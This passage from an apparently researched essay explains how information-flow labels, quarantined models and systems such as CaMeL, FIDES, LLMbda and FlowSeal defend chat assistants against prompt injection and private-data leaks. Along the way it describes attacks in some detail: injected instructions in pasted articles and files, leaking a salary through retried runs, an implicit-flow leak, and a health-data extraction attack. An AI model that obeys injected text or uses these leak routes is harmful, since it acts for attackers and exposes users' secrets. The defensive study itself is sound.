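| The user pasted it | The paste, and sometimes its source | Data, unless the user adopts it |
| A link filled it in | The exact words from the link | Data, unless the user adopts it |
| The user uploaded it | The file | Data |
| The chatbot fetched it | The address and time | Data |

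To "adopt" a pasted text, a user would tell the chatbot to treat it as their own words, perhaps by pressing a button beside it. Without this option, the chatbot would treat even a request the user had written and pasted in as data. But people would also adopt productivity prompts written by strangers. Two marks, one for instructions and one for data, are also too few to express partial delegation, such as "do what this email asks". Zverev and colleagues suggest that additional rotations could represent more levels of authority, but they haven't tested this.

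Suppose the user pastes the article, corrects a spelling mistake, deletes two paragraphs and types a question in the middle. The software can mark the question as typed and the rest as pasted. A correction inside a word is harder to mark, because one token may then contain characters from both sources. The tokenizer could split the token where the source changes. This would probably do little harm, since Zhan and colleagues cite a finding that Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its performance when researchers split its text at random. Deletions are more troublesome. If the user removes "do not" from "do not send the form", the remaining words all come from the article, but the user has created the instruction. The software would mark it as data unless the user adopted it.

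When a user uploads a screenshot, the software can identify who uploaded it but not who wrote the words in it. A screenshot of an email may show the sender's text, the user's draft reply and an advertisement. The three teams tested only text. The software could mark the whole image as data, and any text that another program extracts from it should keep that mark. The model would then also treat a photograph of the user's own handwritten instructions as data, so the user would need to adopt those instructions or type a request.

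*Dictated text.* When the user reads the payroll email aloud, every word comes through the microphone in the user's voice. Software that recognises voices might separate the user from a television in the background, but it couldn't tell the user's own request from a sentence the user is reading out. If the phone's keyboard does the dictation, the chat application may not even be able to tell dictated text from typed text. The user could say where a quotation begins and ends, or mark it on the screen before sending the message, but many people would forget.

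Zhang and colleagues put the model's own output in Ring 1, which the model can draw on freely in later replies. If the model carried a hostile instruction from the article into its summary, as SearchGPT did in Tenable's attack, the instruction would move from an untrusted ring to a trusted one. ASIDE doesn't resolve this problem, because Zverev and colleagues limited it to a single turn.

The application could mark the summary as data, since the model wrote it after reading the article. But the article stays in the context, so by the same reasoning the application would have to mark every later reply as data too, including the answer to the medical question. If the user then writes "go ahead with your second suggestion", the typed words are an instruction, but the action they refer to is in text marked as data.

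## Separate conversations and labelled data

Software around the model can keep such marks itself and refuse any action they don't permit, however the model interprets the text. *Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) proves that part of this work has to happen outside the model. Suppose an attacker and someone entitled to order an action write identical documents requesting it. A rule that sees only the text must give both the same answer, so it either obeys the attacker or refuses the rightful author. Only a record of who wrote each document can distinguish the two cases.

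They also prove that such a record is not enough, because it can't show which of two permitted actions the user wants. A useful assistant therefore needs a model to choose an action and software to decide whether to allow it.

### One model to plan and another to read

Willison proposed a division of this kind in April 2023. In his dual-model pattern, a privileged model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answers and gives the privileged model only their names. The privileged model can then have the software send "summary 1" to the user's manager without reading the summary. According to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), which describes the pattern formally, an injection can only make an answer wrong, not add a tool call.

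ChatGPT's separate search model resembled the quarantined model, except that its answers entered the main conversation as text. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents, includes this looser arrangement among its defences. Its quarantined model writes a cleaned-up summary for the main model to read, and is told to leave out untrusted web addresses and anything that looks like an instruction. The protection therefore depends on how well the model most exposed to the attacker filters the text.

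CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, turns the plan into a program. The privileged model writes the program from the user's request, before any untrusted text arrives, and a special interpreter runs it. When the program needs something from an email, it calls the quarantined model, which returns a value such as a date. The interpreter tags each value with its source and checks the tags before a tool runs.

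*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which plans one step at a time. Its planner may read the trusted parts of a result, such as a date that the mail server added to an email. The software stores the untrusted parts in variables and shows the planner only the variables' names. The planner can query an isolated model about a variable. It can also read the variable's contents itself, but from then on the software treats the planner's decisions as open to outside influence. Before a tool call, FIDES can check that a consequential action comes from a trusted context, and that everyone who will be able to read what the tool sends has permission to read it.

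In one of their examples, the user asks the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to the calendar. The isolated model first returns only yes or no, which the planner reads. If the result is yes, the isolated model extracts the details in a fixed format, and the planner passes them to the calendar without reading them. A hostile email could create a false appointment, but it couldn't make the planner forward the mailbox.

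### The label of a whole conversation

CaMeL and FIDES both build the split between the two models into the system. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents LLMbda, a small programming language that lets the programmer decide when to open a separate conversation. LLMbda's rules apply to conversations as well as individual values, which makes it easier to compare with a chat session.

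Every value in LLMbda carries a set of labels. U means untrusted and S means secret, so there are four possibilities: {}, {U}, {S} and {U, S}. A value with the empty set is trusted and public. When a program combines two values, the result gets the labels of both. A conversation has a label too, which is the union of the labels of all the messages sent to it:

L(conversation) = L(m₁) ∪ L(m₂) ∪ … ∪ L(mₙ)

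The software can't tell which messages influenced the model's reply, so the reply takes the label of the conversation. If the reply contains code, everything the code computes also carries that label.

In the example session, the payroll office wrote the payslip, so strictly it should carry {U, S}, which would make the whole conversation untrusted from turn 1. To see what the article adds, suppose the user has vouched for the payslip, so it carries only {S}. The user wrote the medical question, but it is private, so it also gets {S}.

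| Turn | What the user sends | Label of the message | Label of the conversation and the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Payslip and tax question | {S} | {S} |
| 2 | Follow-up question | {} | {S} |
| 3 | Article and request for a summary | {U} | {U, S} |
| 4 | Follow-up question | {} | {U, S} |
| 5 | Medical question | {S} | {U, S} |

From turn 3, every answer carries {U, S} because the software can no longer rule out that a stranger dictated the answer or that the answer reveals the payslip. The labels apply even if the article has done nothing. A payment tool that requires a value without U would refuse to act on the answer, and an email tool that may not send anything with S to outsiders would refuse to send it to them.

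Conflux reaches a similar result using people's names instead of U and S. It allows an action only if everyone whose text influenced the action has permission to take it. This formalizes the rule that David C repeats. After turn 3, Conflux would block every action that needs a permission in the user's account. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that their rule is safe if the records of authorship are accurate, but they make no claim about how many tasks it still allows.

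### Why ignoring a text is not the same as clearing it

A user who becomes suspicious of the article might type "ignore the article above". In LLMbda, this sends a message with the label {} to a conversation with the label {U, S}, and the union of the two labels is still {U, S}.

The label reflects what happens inside the model. Cheng and Song (2026), in *When the Loop Closes*, point out that an instruction to ignore something leaves it in the context and only adds a competing signal. In the attention step, the model turns its score s for each token already in the context into a weight:

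w_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

The exponential of any finite number is greater than zero, so every token in the context gets some weight. The user's request may make the article's weights very small, and the article will then often have no visible effect. But how small the weights become depends on the model and on what the attacker wrote. They are certain to be zero only if the article isn't in the context. Cheng and Song's paper is mainly a case study of one person's use of a chatbot, but this argument doesn't depend on that person's experience.

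LLMbda has two operations for keeping text out:

- *clear* empties the current conversation and resets its label.
- *fork* runs part of a program in a temporary copy of the conversation. The program then discards the copy and returns to the original, whose messages and label are unchanged. Only the result comes back, with its label.

Using *clear* alone in the main conversation would remove the payslip and the earlier answers along with the article. Using *fork* alone would copy the payslip into the side conversation, where the article could expose it. Garby and colleagues therefore combine the two in a function called *quarantine*, which forks the conversation, clears the copy and submits the question there.

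In turn 3, the side conversation then holds only the article and the request for a summary. The summary is labelled {U}, and the main conversation stays labelled {S}. An instruction in the article can't reveal the payslip, because the model that reads the article never receives the payslip. It also can't affect the medical answer in turn 5, as long as the summary stays out of the main conversation.

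The summary's labels depend on what opens the side conversation. If the user presses a button and the application's own code opens it, the summary carries only U. If the model in the main conversation writes the code that opens it, the decision to open it may depend on the payslip, so LLMbda adds S to everything the code produces, including the summary.

A program can't remove labels by replacing the conversation with a summary of it, because a value keeps its labels wherever the program puts it. Many chatbots make a similar replacement when they compact a long conversation. Under LLMbda's rules, the compacted example session would still carry {U, S}.

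### Bringing the summary back

The user asked for a summary and presumably wants to talk about it. If the application sends the summary to the main conversation, {S} and {U} combine into {U, S}, and the fork has achieved much less. The summary is still untrusted text, as in Tenable's attack.

The application can instead show the summary to the user without sending it to the main conversation. It could keep the side conversation open in a second panel, where the user can ask about the article. The main conversation stays at {S}, but the model there has no access to what the user has just read. If the user copies a sentence into the main conversation, the input box has to record where it came from, or the sentence loses its U label. The summary may still be false.

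Another option is a sealed value. The main model can refer to a summary by a name such as "summary 1" and tell the software to save or send it, without reading the contents. In Costa and colleagues' version, the planner must choose a message's recipient in a trusted context, but the message itself may contain untrusted text. Sealed values suit tasks such as passing a summary to a colleague. They don't let the main model shorten the summary or answer questions about it, and a false claim or malicious link in the summary would reach the colleague unchanged.

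The main model could also receive an answer in a fixed format. A yes or no gives the article's author at most one bit of influence, and a choice from a list of n items gives at most log₂ n bits, so a list of eight topics gives at most three. FIDES can record the format as part of the label, which lets a policy accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted text but refuse a paragraph. One bit can still do harm if the question is important. For example, an article could change the answer from "no" to "yes" when the question is whether the user should apply for a tax refund. Costa and colleagues left fixed formats out of the version they tested because most of the test tasks didn't need them, so their results don't show how well fixed formats work.

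Finally, the user could read the summary and vouch for it. LLMbda's *endorse* operation supports this by removing U from a value but leaving S. The main conversation would stay at {S}, and the user could discuss the summary freely. But the user would have to notice anything the attacker had inserted, such as a natural-looking request for the reader's gross salary. In Garby and colleagues' safer example, the quarantined model sorts an email into one of a few known categories, and the program checks that the answer is on the list and endorses only the category.

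### What the labels guarantee

The formal property behind these rules is noninterference. Garby and colleagues state it for an observer m, who sees every value whose labels all belong to the set m. Setting m = {U} models an outsider who must not learn secrets, while setting m = {S} lets us check whether untrusted text can alter trusted results.

Two conversations are indistinguishable to m, written C₀ ~m C₁, if they differ only in things whose labels hide them from m. For the outsider, two sessions that differ only in the salary on the payslip are indistinguishable. The same relation applies to programs, which may contain labelled data. Let P_m(C, e) be the probability of each outcome that m can see after program e runs in conversation C. Probabilities are necessary because a language model doesn't always give the same reply. The theorem holds for every m:

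if C₀ ~m C₁ and e₀ ~m e₁, then P_m(C₀, e₀) ⌣ P_m(C₁, e₁)

The sign ⌣ means "compatible". Two sets of probabilities are compatible if a third set, totalling at most 1, is at least as large as both for every outcome. If both programs always finish, compatible probabilities must be equal, so the observer learns nothing about the salary.

A program may also fail to finish, and then the probabilities can differ. Suppose it sends an outsider the word "done" with probability 0.9 for one salary and 0.6 for another, and otherwise stops without sending anything. These two sets of probabilities are compatible because a third set, which gives "done" a probability of 1, covers both. The theorem rules out a program that sends "high" with probability 0.9 for one salary and "low" with probability 0.9 for the other, because the probabilities in the third set would have to total 1.8.

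This is why Garby and colleagues call their property termination-insensitive. It leaves uncovered whatever an observer can learn from whether the program finishes. They also prove a limit on this leak:

Δ ≤ (d₀ + d₁)/2

Here Δ is the difference between the two sets of probabilities, and d₀ and d₁ are the two programs' respective chances of failing to finish. In the example with "done", the difference is 0.15 and the limit is 0.25.

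A program that fails a policy check also counts as unfinished, so an attacker who notices that an expected email never arrived may learn one fact. A single run reveals little, but an attacker who can cause many runs can learn more. Garby and colleagues found this weakness in CaMeL. Its interpreter tracks labels during a run, but an ordinary loop outside the interpreter restarts the program after a failure, and nothing tracks what the failure revealed. An attacker who learned one bit per run could work out any whole-number salary below 131,072 in 17 runs.

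They found a second leak inside CaMeL's interpreter, based on a classic example that J. S. Fenton described in 1974. CaMeL would block a program that sends an email directly if the salary is above some threshold, because the sending then visibly depends on a secret. The leaking program takes a detour through two variables, *flag* and *high*, which both start out true and public:

| Step | Salary above the threshold | Salary not above the threshold |
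|---|---|---|
| If the salary is above the threshold, set *flag* to false | *flag* becomes false and secret | Skipped; *flag* stays true and public |
| If *flag* is true, set *high* to false | Skipped; *high* stays true and public | *high* becomes false and stays public |
| If *high* is true, send an email | The email goes out | No email |

In both cases, *high* ends up labelled public although it holds the answer. CaMeL labels a variable secret only on the branch that the program takes, and the leak comes from the branch that the program skips in the second step.

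LLMbda prevents the corresponding leak through a conversation. If a step that depends on a secret would add a message to a public conversation, the program stops with an error. Stopping can still reveal one bit, but LLMbda applies the same rules to the loop that retries a failed program, so an attacker can't repeat the leak freely.

FIDES deliberately gives a weaker guarantee. It tracks secret data that a tool call copies or transforms, but not what an observer could infer from which calls the agent makes. Costa and colleagues considered full noninterference too restrictive because it would in effect forbid every publicly visible action after the agent had read anything private. The guarantee also excludes clues such as timing and network message size.

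Garby and colleagues proved their theorems in Lean, where a computer checks each step, and the theorems apply to the same interpreter that calls the model. According to one theorem, using *endorse* on a text can let an attacker influence the program's trusted results, but it can't turn a secret into a public value. If the user wrongly vouches for a summary, the model may follow an instruction in it, but a tool that blocks S from being sent to outsiders will still block it.

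### "Compare this article with my payslip"

A fork can't separate two documents that the user wants to compare, because one model has to read both. Its answer will carry the labels {U, S}.

The application can still limit what else that model reads by opening a side conversation that contains only the article, the payslip and the question, without the medical history, saved memories or earlier chats. If the application shows the answer only to the user, the main conversation stays at {S}, and the article has no effect on turn 5.

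The rule against sending secrets also applies even if the article completely controls the model in the side conversation. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* describes a similar case, in which an injection gets the quarantined model to quote private notes in a reply that the agent then tries to send. Because the reply was derived from the notes, it counts as private whatever it contains, and the check blocks it. Paraphrasing or encoding the notes could get them past a filter that searches for stolen text, but not past this check. The check has to cover every outbound channel, including images in the answer.

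Some of the payslip can stay out of the side conversation too. *SlotGuard* (2026), a tool for AI agents, replaces private values with placeholders before the text reaches the model's provider. Each placeholder has to keep whatever the model needs for the task, such as the form of a file path. For a tax question, placeholders could replace the user's name, employer and tax number, but probably not the salary.

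Sometimes no single model has to read both documents. If the question is whether the user earns more than a threshold given in the article, a quarantined model can extract the threshold as a number, and ordinary software can compare it with the salary. This works only for comparisons between a few values, and a hostile article could supply a false value.

None of these measures ensures that the answer is true. The article could still lead the model to tell the user that they have overpaid tax and should claim a refund on a certain website. At most, the application can use the label {U, S} as grounds to mark the whole answer as influenced by the article and to leave links inactive.

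### What enforcement costs

Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori in LLMbda and tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Randori writes a program for the user's request, then tests and corrects it in an artificial world where every response is safe to trust. It runs the program on the simulated bank account only after making these corrections. This avoids the leak they found in CaMeL, which occurs through repeated attempts.

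Each of the 16 tasks was tested with nine attacks. With three models and three repetitions, that came to 1,296 attacked runs, and the attack succeeded in two of them. The table also shows their tests of CaMeL with and without its policy checks. Some of the attacked CaMeL runs did not finish, so the last column counts only those that did.

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
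|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 36 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL, checks off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

CaMeL completed little more than half as many tasks with its checks on as with them off. Randori, whose checks were always on, did about as well as CaMeL with its checks off. There were only 16 different tasks, though, so the margins of error are around 20 percentage points.

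Randori does better partly because it can endorse untrusted data. It decides what to endorse when it writes the program, before it has read anything from outside. Without this ability, it completed 30 tasks instead of 36 with Qwen3.7-plus, and 26 instead of 31 with MiMo-v2.5. Endorsement also explains both successful attacks. In each, the user asked the agent to make a payment following the instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. This is the same problem as "do what this email asks". When Randori couldn't endorse the file, the attack failed, but the agent also couldn't complete the task when nobody had tampered with the file.

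The low number of successful attacks is limited evidence that the labels work. In about two thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool that the program for the user's task would never call, so separating planning from reading was generally enough to stop it. CaMeL also resisted more than 99% of attacks even with its checks off. The attacks may also be weak against current models. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), AgentDojo's standard injections succeeded only 0.2% of the time against an agent with no added defence, while attacks that planted false data succeeded 49.1% of the time. The proof is a better reason to trust LLMbda's labels, because it holds for any reply the model might give.

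FIDES involves a similar loss of usefulness. With GPT-4o and no checks, an ordinary agent completed 70–99% of the tasks in AgentDojo's four settings, while FIDES with its checks on completed 41–59%. FIDES still did eight percentage points better on average than the ordinary agent with checks, and no attack that violated the policies succeeded. Hu, Jacob and colleagues write in *Twin Agent* (2026) that designs of this kind often make agents less useful and need a lot of engineering for each task.

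### From agent tasks to open conversation

A banking task begins with one request from the user, and the agent can write its whole program before it reads anything untrusted. In a chat, the user's next question often depends on the last answer. By turn 5 of the example session, the article has been in the conversation for two turns, and the agent could not have planned for the medical question at turn 1. Randori's rehearsal has no obvious equivalent in a chat either, because the application can't rehearse what the user will ask next.

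The tests also rely on labels that a chatbot doesn't have. Costa and colleagues treat everything in the user's messages as trusted and public by default. That default would be wrong in the example session, where the pasted article is untrusted and the medical question is private. *SecPO* (2026), a paper on training models to resist injection, counts "a copied paragraph" as untrusted input. But it assumes someone has told the agent which parts of its input to trust, and excludes cases where the agent would have to work this out. The input box would need to record the source of each passage before any of LLMbda's rules could help a chatbot.

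The success of an attack also has to be judged differently in a chat. AgentDojo mostly checks whether the agent carried out an action, such as a payment. Costa and colleagues reviewed the attacks that AgentDojo had counted as successful and discounted those that only changed the wording of a text without affecting the agent's actions or revealing secrets. FIDES also lets replies to the user through without a check. These choices are reasonable for an assistant whose job is to make a payment, but someone who asks about a medical complaint relies on the reply itself, so an attack that slants it does harm.

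Some parts carry over to a chatbot. Separating conversations requires deciding which texts each conversation may hold, but not predicting what the user will ask. The check on S before anything leaves the session is the same for a chatbot as for a banking agent. The guarantees about U help least, because once the article enters a conversation, they allow the chatbot to do almost nothing but talk.

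### Assistants that keep files and deal with other people

Some assistants now keep notes or answer messages for the user. A fork protects the main conversation only while the summary stays outside it. If the assistant saves the summary in a file and opens the file a week later, the stranger's text comes back, and the assistant may mistake it for the user's own notes unless the software stored the label with it. *DualView*, a July 2026 design from Seoul National University's CompSec, addresses this problem in personal agents such as OpenClaw, which read files, run commands and write to the user's computer. It shows the agent a version of the environment in which symbols replace untrusted text, while the user sees the original. This extends the sealed value from one conversation to the user's files, and the user can still open and read everything.

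A second danger comes from people who ask the assistant for private information. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) studied assistants that relied on instructions to protect such information. In one attack, someone shares a page of true and false statements about a person's health and asks the assistant to tidy it up. The assistant writes nothing private, but the statements it refuses to delete are the true ones. FIDES doesn't track this kind of leak, in which the assistant's choice of actions reveals the information.

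Shim and colleagues' three new attacks obtained between 43.8% and 75.6% of the private items against one carefully written set of instructions, while older attacks had obtained at most 3%. They attribute this to the location of the defence. The assistant had to recognise a request for private information within a conversation that the attacker was helping to write, so disguising the request avoided every later check.

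FlowSeal labels private records by source and checks every attempt to write or share something, whether or not the assistant considers it sensitive. In all of its developers' tests, it reduced leaks to between 0% and 3.3%. The assistant completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks with FlowSeal, compared with 75.9% with the best of the other defences. On live Gmail and Notion accounts, the tidying attack obtained 34.7% of the private items under an earlier defence and none under FlowSeal.

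FlowSeal still uses a model to judge whether an outgoing text reveals a protected record, but that model runs separately from the assistant's conversation, and the assistant can't skip the check. Shim and colleagues did not try to defend against prompt injection and note that it could subvert the assistant's plan. An assistant that reads the pasted article and also answers the user's messages would need protection against both leaks and injection.
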